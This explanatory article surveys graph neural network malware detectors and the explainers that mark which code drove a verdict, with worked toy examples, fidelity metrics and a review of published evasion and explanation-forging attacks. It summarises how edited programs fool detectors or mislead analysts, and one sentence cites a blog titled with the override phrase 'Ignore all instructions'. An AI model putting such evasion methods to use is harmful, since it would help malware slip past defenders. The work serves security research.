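# Can explanations of a learned classifier be trusted when an adversary can edit the input? Evidence from graph-based malware detectors

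## What does a graph-based malware detector see, and why explain it?

Malware is software built to do harm, such as stealing data, spying on a user or locking files for ransom. For a long time antivirus products relied mainly on signatures, which are patterns from known malicious files and do little against a program that nobody has catalogued yet. Machine-learning detectors instead learn from large collections of malicious and harmless programs, then score new ones. Some of them turn each program into a graph, a set of points (nodes) connected by lines (edges), and pass it to a graph neural network (GNN), which classifies a graph or its nodes by passing information along the edges. A GNN gives no reasons for its score, so researchers run a second tool, an explainer, to mark the part of the graph that supposedly drove the score. An analyst has to decide whether to believe the explanation,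 and the program may come from someone who wants to mislead them.

### From file to graph

An executable file is a long string of bytes. Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* that to get a graph from it, an analyst first has to undo any packing or encryption. A disassembler then translates the bytes into assembly code, a readable form of the processor's elementary instructions, and other software works out which piece of code can run after which. This is called static analysis because it doesn't run the program. Dynamic analysis runs the program in an isolated environment and records what happens. It gets around some methods of hiding code, but it takes more resources and covers only part of what the program can do.

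Researchers mostly build these graphs at one of two levels of detail. In a function call graph, the nodes are the program's functions and the edges are the calls between them. A control flow graph is more detailed. Its nodes are basic blocks, which are runs of instructions with no jump in the middle, and its edges are the possible jumps between blocks. Control flow graphs make up 26% of the graphs used in the literature that Shokouhinejad and colleagues surveyed, and function call graphs make up 24.7%.

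Suppose a program that poses as a photo viewer has six functions. It starts in `main`, which calls `draw_window`, `load_settings` and `list_files`. `list_files` calls `encrypt_file`, which calls `send_key` to send the encryption key to a distant server. The function call graph therefore has six nodes and five edges. (The names are included for readability; a disassembler often cannot recover them.) Inside `load_settings`, the control flow graph has four blocks. The first checks for a settings file, the second reads the file if it exists, the third fills in default values otherwise, and the fourth returns. Two edges leave the first block and two enter the last, so the graph forms a diamond.

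A function call graph leaves out a lot of detail about a program. *Mal2GCN* (2021) defines an edge to mean only that one function calls another at some point, so the edge is the same whether the call happens once or a thousand times.

The information attached to each node also varies between detectors. Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026), in *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks*, give each assembly instruction a numerical code and describe a basic block by the sum of its instructions' codes, which discards the order of the instructions. Malhotra, Potika and Stamp (2023), in *A Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, classified Android malware from its function call graphs and used only Local Degree Profiles, which record how many connections a function has and a few statistics on how many its neighbours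 have. Such a model has no information about what a function such as `encrypt_file` does, only about the pattern of calls around it.

### From graph to score

A GNN starts from each node's own numbers and lets neighbours exchange them, a process that researchers call message passing. In one round every node collects a message from each neighbour, combines the messages in a way that ignores their order, and uses the result to update its own numbers. The general rule that Higgins and colleagues give comes down to two steps:

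$$m_v = \bigoplus_{u \in N(v)} \phi(h_v, h_u), \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = \gamma(h_v, m_v)$$

Here $h_v$ is the list of numbers at node $v$ before the round, $h_v^{\text{new}}$ is the list after it, and $N(v)$ is the set of the node's neighbours. The function $\phi$ computes a message, $\bigoplus$ combines the messages into $m_v$ by adding them, averaging them or taking the largest, and $\gamma$ updates the node's list. Training determines exactly what $\phi$ and $\gamma$ compute.

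For the photo viewer, suppose each function has two numbers, its count of file operations and its count of network operations. Suppose also that each node receives its neighbours' numbers as messages and adds them to its own, regardless of which function calls which.

| Function | Calls | File, network at the start | File, network after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| `main` | `draw_window`, `load_settings`, `list_files` | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
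| `draw_window` | none | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| `load_settings` | none | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| `list_files` | `encrypt_file` | 2, 0 | 5, 0 |
| `encrypt_file` | `send_key` | 3, 0 | 5, 2 |
| `send_key` | none | 0, 2 | 3, 2 |

At the start, no function had both numbers above zero. After one round, `encrypt_file` and `send_key` do, so the numbers now show that file-handling code is next to network code. A second round would carry some information about the network activity to `list_files`, two calls away from `send_key`.

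To produce one score for the whole program, the detector first pools the numbers at all the nodes, which means combining them into a single list, for example by averaging. The six functions average 17/6, or about 2.83, for files and 4/6, or about 0.67, for the network. A last layer turns these averages into a score. With made-up weights of 0.5 for files and 3 for the network, and a constant of −2, the total is about 1.42. The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-1.42})$ converts this to a score of about 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the detector raises an alert above 0.5, it flags the photo viewer.

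A working GNN does the same with much longer lists of numbers and with learned non-linear functions instead of plain addition. The graphs it processes are so large that Shokouhinejad and colleagues devote part of their survey to methods for shrinking them. Nobody can trace a score back through these calculations by hand.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Security analysts need help partly because there is so much malware. Shokouhinejad and colleagues cite an AV-Test Institute estimate of more than 360,000 new samples a day, and analysts have to choose which alerts to investigate. A score of 0.80 alone is a poor basis for that choice. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), opaque triage leads people to trust the machine too much or too little.

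In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners about what they would do with explanations. Ten wanted to check whether the model was right. Nine wanted to understand the attack, and some of the analysts said an explanation would help them decide whether and how to follow up an alert. Someone hunting for the malicious code can start with the part the explanation marks, reading `encrypt_file` and `send_key` before the other four functions. This saves a minute in a toy program and perhaps a day in a real one. But a basic block can hold many instructions, and Higgins and colleagues point out that marking a block doesn't show which of them mattered.

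Developers use explanations differently, to catch models that have learned irrelevant cues. Collections of harmless programs often come from an operating system's files, and a model trained on them may learn to recognise the operating system rather than harmlessness. Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, looked for such cues in MalConv and BBDNN, two detectors that take raw bytes as input and use no graph. They applied integrated gradients, which assigns a relevance value to each part of the input, to 210 malicious and 210 harmless Windows files, and added up the relevance by region of the file. For BBDNN on harmless files, 41% of the relevance fell on slack bytes, the empty padding that a compiler leaves between sections, and 48% on the code. For MalConv the shares were 26% and 54%. On malicious files the padding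 received only 9% to 11%.

Padding does nothing when a program runs, so both models seem to rely partly on how the compiler laid out the file. The exact shares deserve little weight because the sample is small and a region's total relevance grows with its size. The finding also depends on integrated gradients being accurate about the models' behaviour, so a developer who acts on it is already trusting an explainer.

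Still, explanations seem better justified for developers than for analysts. Fifteen of the 18 people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed thought highlighted features would help, but this was only an expectation. When Nyre-Yu and colleagues studied an explanation tool in actual use, they found that analysts made little use of it and became no more accurate, according to the summary in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026).

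### What a faithful explanation would be

The usual tool is a post-hoc explainer, which tries to identify the parts of an input that drove an already trained model's output. *CFGExplainer* (2022) is one example and, to its creators' knowledge, the first work to explain a GNN's malware verdicts. It returns an explanatory subgraph, a small set of nodes and edges that it marks as the reason for the prediction. The alternative is to build subgraph selection into the model, so that the same subgraph serves for both the prediction and the explanation.

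A post-hoc explainer can be used without redesigning the detector. But because the explainer is separate from the model, its explanation can differ from what the model computes, as Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) note in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model relied on.

The photo viewer is small enough that we can check an explanation by removing an edge and recomputing the score. Removing the edge between `encrypt_file` and `send_key` lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.54, while removing the edge between `main` and `draw_window` doesn't change it. An explanation that marks the first edge is therefore faithful on this point, and one that marks the second is not, even if it looks sensible to an analyst.

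A faithful explanation shows what the detector relied on, which may not be the harmful code. If a detector relies on something irrelevant, such as compiler padding, a faithful explainer will mark the padding. This helps the developer find a bug, but it doesn't help an analyst locate the malicious code.

### What an attacker may want

An adversary who can edit the program has two outputs to aim at, the verdict and the explanation.

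An evasion attack is an edit, made after training, that causes a wrong prediction. For example, the photo viewer still encrypts files but now scores below 0.5. An explanation attack keeps the prediction and changes the explanation. This can help a malware author even though the alert still goes off, because analysts usually investigate an alert before acting on it. One practitioner who spoke to Mink and colleagues had never met anyone who reacted to an alert without investigating it first, and another worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false positive. If the explainer marks `draw_window`, the analyst finds ordinary code that draws a window and may well close the case.

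A joint attack causes a wrong prediction and also keeps the edit out of the explanation. This matters because some defenders hope to use explanations to detect tampering, expecting an edit strong enough to change the prediction to appear in its explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish attackers who preserve the unedited input's explanation from those who replace it with a new one. Both methods can hide the edit.

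Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives standard definitions. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. The attacker might know the architecture but not the trained parameters, or might know how the defender turns raw files into features, an assumption that NIST singles out as important in cybersecurity. For attacks on explanations, the scale also has to cover the explainer. A malware author who can test files against a detector can't necessarily read its explanations, because the vendor may show them only to its customers' analysts.

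NIST regards white-box attacks as a worst-case test and black-box attacks as the most practical. A successful white-box attack therefore shows that a weakness exists, but it is weaker evidence that an ordinary malware author could find it.

In many uses of machine learning, nobody has a motive to manipulate the input. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. The photographer was not trying to fool anyone, so the developers could trust an explanation that highlighted the watermark. But a malware author writes the functions and the calls between them, and so decides much of what the graph looks like. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, describes real-world techniques that malware authors are already developing to obstruct or defeat AI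 analysis of their programs. Yet few of the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed named robustness to attack as a key factor in choosing a tool. Noppel argues that an explanation method whose output can be forged can leave a system more vulnerable than having no explanations at all, because operators may accept a convincing explanation without checking it.

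## How does an explainer pick out the code it blames?

The photo viewer's graph has only five edges, so removing them one at a time was enough to check an explanation of it. The largest control flow graph in the data behind *CFGExplainer* has 13,576 edges. Single removals can also miss edges whose effect appears only when they are removed together. If a program can send stolen data by either of two routes, removing one may leave the score unchanged, and someone who tests edges singly would conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination quickly becomes infeasible, because a graph with $n$ edges has $2^n$ subgraphs. Five edges give 32 subgraphs, and 300 edges give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Explainers therefore approximate, and what they mark depends partly on how they approximate.

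### GNNExplainer: a new search for every program

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known approximation. It gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 instead of keeping or deleting it. A weight of 0.5 halves the messages that pass along the edge. Together, the weights form the edge mask $M$, and the detector can score the weakened graph $G_M$ like any other graph. Small changes in the weights now produce small changes in the score, so the explainer can improve the mask gradually.

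It does so by lowering a loss, a number that is large when the mask is a bad explanation. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, write the loss in a form that covers GNNExplainer and several of its successors:

$$L(M) = \ell\big(f(G_M),\, y\big) + C(M)$$

Here $f$ is the detector and $y$ is the verdict to explain. The first term, the prediction loss, grows as the detector assigns a lower probability to $y$ on the masked graph. In GNNExplainer it is $-\log P(y \mid G_M)$. The second term, the constraint, discourages masks that would be useless to a reader. Without it, a mask that keeps everything would usually achieve a very low loss. GNNExplainer penalises the sum of the weights, which discourages large explanations, and adds an entropy term that pushes each weight towards 0 or 1.

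The explainer then repeats one step, known as gradient descent:

$$M \leftarrow M - r\,\frac{\partial L(M)}{\partial M}$$

The explainer uses the derivative to move each edge weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate $r$ controls the size of the step. The detector itself doesn't change. At the end, the explainer keeps the $k$ edges with the highest weights as the explanatory subgraph.

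The photo viewer's detector is simple enough to follow this by hand. Suppose every weight starts at 0.5, the constraint is 0.1 times the sum of the weights, and the learning rate is 1. (GNNExplainer adjusts an unbounded number for each edge and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The table adjusts the weights directly and stops them at 0 and 1, and it leaves out the entropy term.)

| Edge | Weight at the start | After one step | At the end |
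|---|---|---|---|
| `main`–`draw_window` | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| `main`–`load_settings` | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0 |
| `main`–`list_files` | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0 |
| `list_files`–`encrypt_file` | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| `encrypt_file`–`send_key` | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Every edge kept carries the same penalty, but the last two raise the malicious score enough to outweigh it. The final masked graph scores 0.76, slightly below the full graph's 0.80. With $k = 2$, the explanation is the chain from `list_files` through `encrypt_file` to `send_key`, which is roughly what an analyst would hope for.

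Raising the penalty from 0.10 to 0.15 and rerunning the search reduces the weight of `list_files`–`encrypt_file` to 0, leaving only `encrypt_file`–`send_key` with a nonzero weight. If the analyst still asks for two edges, the second is an arbitrary choice among the four edges with zero weight. The detector and the program are unchanged, so the difference comes entirely from the explainer's penalty setting.

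Unlike a real detector's loss, the toy detector's loss has a single lowest point, so the search ends there wherever it starts. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation assumes convexity, roughly a bowl-shaped loss, and that neural networks don't satisfy this assumption. In their experiments, the search often reached a good explanation anyway. When the task is to classify a whole graph, GNNExplainer may mark scattered fragments of code rather than one connected piece.

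The main tests used artificial networks with planted patterns. In one, Ying and colleagues attached 80 five-node "houses" to a random network of 300 nodes, then trained a GNN to label each node by its position in a house, or as outside one. A good explainer should mark the edges of the house. Across four such datasets, GNNExplainer was on average 17.1% more accurate than the alternatives, and up to 43.0% more accurate on the hardest. The alternatives used gradients or the attention weights that some GNNs compute. These figures are valid only if the GNN relied on the planted pattern. The tests also set the explanation's size to that of the pattern, which nobody knows for a real program.

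### PGExplainer: one network for many programs

GNNExplainer starts from nothing for each program, which is slow if there are thousands of alerts. PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, trains one extra neural network to do the marking for all of them. Its input is the list of numbers that each node has after the GNN's last round of message passing, which researchers call the node's embedding. PGExplainer joins the embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$ of an edge's two ends and turns them into a score:

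$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}_\Psi([z_i;\, z_j])$$

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network, and $\Psi$ for its parameters, which are the same for every edge of every graph.

To train it, Luo and colleagues compute the scores for a collection of graphs and draw random subgraphs from each, favoring high-scoring edges. They run these subgraphs through the unchanged GNN, compare the predictions with those for the full graphs, and adjust $\Psi$ to bring the two closer. The loss is nearly the same as GNNExplainer's, summed over many graphs, and a size penalty again keeps the explanations small. After training, explaining a new graph takes a single pass over its edges. Luo and colleagues measured speeds up to 108 times GNNExplainer's.

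For the photo viewer, PGExplainer would therefore score `encrypt_file`–`send_key` using what it learned from other programs where file-handling code sits next to network code. That should help if the new program resembles the old ones. If it doesn't, PGExplainer runs no second search that could correct the score, and a systematic error learned in training will affect every explanation it produces.

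Luo and colleagues report that PGExplainer achieves up to 24.7% better accuracy than the best earlier method on graph classification. One example uses a molecule from MUTAG, a collection of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. PGExplainer marked both of the molecule's NO₂ groups, which chemists know to be mutagenic. GNNExplainer marked part of one group and the carbon rings, which also occur in harmless molecules. So two explainers of the same general design can mark different parts of the input for the same prediction.

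Luo and colleagues also warn that their method puts GNNs at risk, since it extracts the parts of the graph that change a prediction when disturbed. A vendor of malware detectors therefore has reason to be careful about who sees the explanations.

### CFGExplainer: ranking blocks of code

Both methods mark edges, but malware analysts read code, and in a control flow graph the code is in the nodes. CFGExplainer therefore ranks the nodes, called basic blocks, using two small neural networks. The first takes each block's embedding and gives the block a score between 0 and 1. CFGExplainer multiplies the embedding by that score, so a block with a score near 0 contributes almost nothing. The second network predicts the GNN's classification from the weighted embeddings. The two networks are trained together, and the second can match the GNN only if the first gives high scores to blocks that carry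 useful information, so nobody has to label the important blocks by hand.

To explain a program, CFGExplainer removes the lowest-scoring tenth of the blocks (or another share the analyst chooses), cuts their edges, recomputes the embeddings of the remaining blocks, and scores them again. It repeats this until only the last tenth is left, then ranks the blocks in reverse order of removal.

The scores measure how useful a block is to the second network, which stands in for the GNN's final layers but could reach the same verdict from different blocks. *CFGExplainer* partly addresses this problem by having the original GNN classify each program from only its top-ranked blocks. The data consisted of 1,056 graphs, split equally among eleven malware families and one harmless class, and the GNN classified 98% of them correctly when given the whole graph. The comparison included SubgraphX, which searches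 through many subgraphs and rates each with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

| Explainer | GNN's accuracy on the top 10% of blocks | On the top 20% | Minutes per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFGExplainer | 52.4% | 70.6% | 3.9 |
| PGExplainer | 19.0% | 33.9% | 6.4 |
| SubgraphX | 15.9% | 19.5% | 127.8 |
| GNNExplainer | 10.5% | 16.7% | 42.8 |

Guessing among twelve equally common classes would be right 8.3% of the time, so the GNN did barely better than chance when given only the top tenth of blocks as ranked by GNNExplainer. The times exclude the training that two of the explainers need beforehand, a little over two hours for CFGExplainer and nearly three for PGExplainer. The comparison probably favors CFGExplainer somewhat, because it is based on blocks and only CFGExplainer learns to rank blocks directly. But the margin is wide enough that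 this advantage is unlikely to explain all of it.

Even the best-performing explainer leaves an analyst with a lot of code to read, since a fifth of the largest graph is about 1,470 blocks. The researchers examined the top fifth in 11 to 15 samples per family and found suspicious patterns there, such as instructions that scramble data with the XOR operation. Compilers also routinely use XOR to set a register to zero, so finding it in the marked code is good evidence only if such patterns are less common in the unmarked code.

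### What newer explainers add

An analyst can't tell from a block's high score what the block does. In *Dual Explanations via Subgraph Matching for Malware Detection*, Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025) try to explain what blocks do with SubMatch, which compares a flagged program with a library of earlier explanations. To build the library, they run an ordinary explainer on training programs that the GNN classified correctly and extract a connected subgraph from each. They keep a subgraph only if the GNN gives it, on its own, the same label as the whole program. When the GNN flags a new program, SubMatch looks for the stored subgraphs inside it. A node gains a point for each malicious subgraph it matches and loses one for each harmless subgraph. If it matches both kinds, only the malicious matches count.

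The test used only 115 malicious and 320 harmless programs, with 23 of the malicious ones held back for testing. When SubMatch required both the structure and the contents of the blocks to match exactly, it found matches in at most 16 of the 23, and none of the matches were with harmless subgraphs. The rest got no explanation. When the contents were matched more loosely, some nodes matched both malicious and harmless subgraphs.

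An analyst may well find a SubMatch explanation easier to use than a bare list of edges. But a match shows only that some code resembles code an explainer marked in an earlier program, which doesn't establish that the GNN relied on it in this one. If the first explainer marked the wrong code, the mistake also goes into the library used for matching.

Another line of work deals with detectors that are themselves getting more complicated. A mixture-of-experts model contains several predictors, the experts, and a router that decides how much each one counts for a given input. Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection*, built one with six experts, of which the router normally picks two. They explain each chosen expert separately and combine the results with the router's own weights:

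$$\beta_e = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \beta_{i,e}$$

Here $\beta_{i,e}$ is the importance of edge $e$ to expert $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight the router gives that expert. If the router weights two experts at 0.7 and 0.3, and their importance scores for an edge are 0.9 and 0.2, the edge's combined importance is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$. An unweighted average would be 0.55, which overstates the influence of the expert with the lower weight.

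On 831 programs, the best version of this model detected malware with 93.6% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for the best ordinary GNN tested. Its explanations also scored higher than those of the other mixture-of-experts versions. However, the weighted sum behind these explanations treats the router's weights as fixed, so it leaves out any influence an edge may have on which expert the router selects.

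A simpler way to handle disagreement between explainers is to combine them. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) does this with RankFusion, which merges the outputs of the best-performing explainers.

### Scoring an explanation

Researchers use several scores to judge which explainer "performed best". In another made-up example, an invoice viewer steals passwords. The detector gives it a malicious score of 0.95, and the explainer marks two edges, `read_passwords`–`pack_data` and `pack_data`–`upload`. The marked part alone scores 0.90, and the program without it scores 0.40.

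Fidelity compares these numbers. Let $p$ be the detector's score for its original verdict, $G$ the full graph, $S$ the marked part and $G \setminus S$ the rest. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, give the two usual versions, which researchers average over many graphs:

$$\text{Fid}_+ = p(G) - p(G \setminus S), \qquad \text{Fid}_- = p(G) - p(S)$$

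$\text{Fid}_+$ is the drop after removing the marked part, here 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. A high value means that the marked part was necessary to the prediction, in the terms of *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022). $\text{Fid}_-$ is the drop after keeping only the marked part, here 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. A low value means that the part was sufficient, so this explanation is good on both measures. $\text{Fid}_+$ is negative when the detector grows more confident without the marked part. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) treats a negative value as a sign that the explainer failed to find the important nodes.

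Neither number proves that the explainer found everything the detector used. Suppose the invoice viewer also contained a routine that logs keystrokes, and either routine alone was enough to set off the detector. Removing the password routine would then hardly lower the score, so $\text{Fid}_+$ would be close to zero for an explanation that correctly marked that routine but missed the other. An explainer can also score well by marking too much, because, as *BAGEL* (2022) points out, the full input is a faithful explanation too. Fidelity is therefore comparable only between explanations of about the same size, which is why CFGExplainer's tests fixed the share of blocks.

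Some researchers count changed verdicts and ignore the size of the drop. The mixture-of-experts study does this and combines the two fidelities into a characterization score, the harmonic mean of $\text{Fid}_+$ and $1 - \text{Fid}_-$. With an alert threshold of 0.5, the invoice viewer's marked part alone is still classified as malicious and the rest is not, so $\text{Fid}_+$ is 1, $\text{Fid}_-$ is 0 and the characterization score is 1, the highest possible. Using the drops of 0.55 and 0.05 in the same formula gives 0.70. If the rest of the program had scored 0.51 instead of 0.40, counting verdicts would have given a characterization score of 0, the lowest possible. Averaging over many programs smooths out these jumps, but readers should check which version of fidelity a figure reports.

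Explanation accuracy compares the marked part with a known right answer, the set $T$ of edges that someone planted or annotated. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, use the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(S, T) = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}$$

If an analyst had annotated `find_browser`–`read_passwords` as well as the two marked edges, the accuracy would be 2/3. Where several answers are equally valid, Agarwal and colleagues use the one that best matches the explanation. The accuracy is calculated without reference to the detector, so an explanation that agrees with the analyst can get a perfect score even if it is unrelated to how the detector reached its verdict.

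Now someone edits the program. The detector still calls it malicious, but the explainer marks `read_passwords`–`pack_data` and `main`–`show_invoice`, so one of the two original edges has gone from the explanation. Li and colleagues measure the share of explanatory edges that changed:

$$\frac{|E_S - (E_S \cap \tilde{E}_S)|}{|E_S|}$$

The set of marked edges is $E_S$ before the edit and $\tilde{E}_S$ after it. The result is 0 if the explanation is the same and 1 if it is completely different. Li and colleagues call this an "overlap ratio", which is confusing because a higher value means less overlap.

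| Score for the invoice viewer | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $\text{Fid}_+$, marked part removed | 0.95 − 0.40 | 0.55 |
| $\text{Fid}_-$, marked part alone | 0.95 − 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Explanation accuracy before the edit | 2 shared edges out of 3 | 0.67 |
| Explanation accuracy after the edit | 1 shared edge out of 4 | 0.25 |
| Share of explanatory edges changed | 1 of the 2 original edges | 0.50 |
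| Jaccard index between the two explanations | 1 shared edge out of 3 | 0.33 |

The last two rows describe the same event, so a report that "half the explanation changed" and one that "the explanations overlap by a third" could come from the same data.

The share of changed edges doesn't show which explanation, if either, was right. The edit may have misled the explainer, or it may have changed what the detector relies on, in which case a faithful explanation should change too. The explanation may also have changed by chance, because some explainers start from random weights and can give different answers for the same file. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests for this by running an explainer twice on one unedited input, and calls the agreement between the runs stability. Other researchers use "stability" for agreement between the explanations of an input and a slightly altered copy. Agarwal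 and colleagues, for example, look for the largest difference in explanations across small alterations that leave the model's behaviour nearly unchanged. Before attributing a changed explanation to an edit, researchers should know how much the explanation varies without one.

A stable explanation isn't necessarily a good one, since a program that always marked the first two edges in the file would be perfectly repeatable. When Agarwal and colleagues compared eight explainers, PGExplainer's explanations were the least unstable, but SubgraphX's were the most accurate and the most faithful on average, and no method did well on everything. Explanations were also much less faithful when the planted pattern was a house than when it was a triangle. This is discouraging for malware analysis, where the relevant code may run to hundreds of blocks.

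### Testing on programs that could not exist

A deeper problem with fidelity is that the detector learned from whole programs, and what remains after the marked edges are removed isn't one. The low score of 0.40 may only show how the detector reacts to an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in its training data, and not that it lost its evidence. The same doubt applies to the 0.90 for the marked part alone, probably more strongly, since two edges look even less like a program.

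Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with MUTAG. The NO₂ group that makes a molecule mutagenic has only two edges, so testing whether it is sufficient means running the GNN on a graph far smaller than those it was trained on. Its prediction may then be wrong even though the explanation is right. *GInX-Eval* (2023) shows this effect in a GNN trained on MUTAG. In the GNN's internal representations, the extracted explanations of a toxic molecule lay closer to the non-toxic molecules than to the toxic ones, and the GNN classified valid toxic fragments as non-toxic. These misclassifications would have lowered the explainer's fidelity score.

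Malware detectors may have the same weakness. In the data for the mixture-of-experts study, malicious programs averaged about 26,000 nodes and harmless ones about 9,000. A detector trained on such data could learn that small graphs tend to be harmless. Cutting a malicious program down to its marked part would then lower its malware score, regardless of which part the explainer had marked. This possibility also makes CFGExplainer's results hard to interpret. When the GNN was given only the fifth of blocks that CFGExplainer ranked highest, its accuracy fell from 98% to 70.6%, but the loss due to missing evidence can't be separated from the loss due to the unnatural shape of the remaining graph.

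How the graph is cut also affects $\text{Fid}_-$, even when the explanation and the verdict stay the same. In the photo viewer, suppose we keep only the two marked edges but leave the other three functions in place, unconnected. The score is 0.76, compared with 0.80 for the full program, so $\text{Fid}_-$ is 0.04. If we delete those functions as well, the score rises to 0.98 because the detector now averages over three busy functions instead of six, and $\text{Fid}_-$ becomes −0.18.

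GNNExplainer chooses its mask by running the detector on graphs whose edges have weights such as 0.43, although a program can't make a fraction of a call. If the detector behaves oddly on such inputs, the explainer will fit the mask to that behaviour. A high fidelity score doesn't rule this out, because the fidelity test also runs the detector on artificial graphs.

Retraining the detector on cut-down graphs would make them familiar, but it would also produce a different detector from the one that needs explaining. Zheng and colleagues instead propose modified fidelity measures that are less sensitive to the shift. In their experiments on artificial and real data, these measures agreed better with comparisons against known answers. An easier precaution is to score random explanations of the same size, as Agarwal and colleagues do. If removing two random edges from the invoice viewer also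 lowered its score to 0.40, the drop of 0.55 would be no evidence for the explanation. When Agarwal and colleagues used explainers to mark node features instead of edges, the most faithful one beat random marking by only 0.001.

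## How easily does an edited program fool the detector?

A detector scores a graph, but a malware author has to edit a program, which must still work afterwards. In many published attacks, the researchers change the graph, or the numbers attached to it, and never build a matching program.

### Changing the numbers and changing the program

The photo viewer's two network operations, both in `send_key`, add more to the malicious score than all its file operations together. If $n$ is the number of network operations and everything else is unchanged, the total that goes into the logistic function is $n - 0.58$. The score falls below the alert threshold of 0.5 when this total is negative, which requires $n$ to be below 0.58. Since a program can't perform a fraction of an operation, $n$ would have to be 0. The score would then be 0.36, but the program would no longer send the encryption key to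 the attacker.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, put the distinction in general terms. Let $z$ be the program, $\varphi(z)$ the features that the detector extracts from it, and $g$ the classifier. An attack in feature space looks for a change $\delta$ to the features. An attack in problem space looks for a change $T$ to the program itself:

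$$g(\varphi(z) + \delta) = \text{harmless}, \qquad g(\varphi(T(z))) = \text{harmless}$$

Problem-space attacks are harder because $\varphi$ usually has no inverse. An attacker who knows which features would evade the detector still doesn't know how to write a program that has them, and there may be no such program. A real edit meant to alter one feature also usually alters others, and some of those side effects may raise the score again.

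Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on any problem-space attack. Two of these are available transformations and preserved semantics. Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make automatically, which may include adding code but not removing it. Preserved semantics means that the program still does what its author wants. No procedure can determine whether two programs behave the same for every possible pair, so researchers test the original and edited versions, and they will miss any difference the tests don't cover.

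Plausibility means that the edited program looks ordinary to a person who inspects it. This is hard to check automatically, and it is especially relevant to explanations, because an explainer sends an analyst to read particular pieces of code. The last constraint is robustness to preprocessing. The edit has to survive whatever the defender does to the file before the model scores it, such as deleting code that can never run. (An attacker who wants to change only the explanation faces the same four constraints.)

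Many early attacks were weak by this standard. Pierazzi and colleagues describe one on Android detectors that preserved the app's behaviour, but a simple check for unused permissions would have undone it. Their own attack produced working Android apps, usually within minutes, that evaded both the well-known detector DREBIN and a hardened version of it. This shows that an attack can meet the constraints, but the result doesn't transfer directly to GNNs because DREBIN takes a list of features as input rather than a graph.

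### Early attacks on graph-based detectors

Attackers first targeted detectors that read raw bytes. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), they moved on to control flow graphs as defences for the byte-level detectors matured. The main defence was adversarial training, or training the detector on edited programs with their correct labels.

*MANIS* (Xu, Kolosnjaji and colleagues, 2020) attacked Adagio, an Android detector that reads function call graphs but summarises them with a fixed rule instead of a GNN. The white-box attack made Adagio classify 72.2% of malicious apps as harmless, and increased the number of nodes by 22.7% on average. Adding nodes at random never succeeded more than 3.81% of the time, even with 50% more nodes, so the attack worked because of which nodes it added.

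The result also depended heavily on how the detector encoded the graph. When Xu and colleagues switched to another encoding of the same graph, the success rate of that attack dropped to 6.01%, while the detector's accuracy fell only from about 95% to 93%. The new encoding was only a partial defence, because a different attack in the same study still succeeded against it about a third of the time. All of these rates come from edited graph data. Xu and colleagues describe how to package the changes into an app, but they report no test of whether the apps still worked.

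Attackers may not need access to the detector. In *IoT-based Android Malware Detection Using Graph Neural Network With Adversarial Defense* (2025, first appeared in 2022), the attack used a substitute GNN instead of the detector. It was slightly more effective when the two had the same architecture, but it still worked when they didn't, so a vendor can't rely on keeping the architecture secret.

Zapzalka, Salem and Mohaisen also used a substitute in *Semantics-Preserving Node Injection Attacks Against GNN-based ACFG Malware Classifiers*. They attacked a GNN that read control flow graphs of Linux programs and classified 96.67% of its test programs correctly. In their grey-box setting, the attacker knew which features the GNN used and could query it, but did not have its parameters or training data. Under a tight limit on changes, the best attack had an evasion rate of 94.83% and changed 2.49%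 of the instructions. An earlier method had an evasion rate of 79.50% with slightly more changes.

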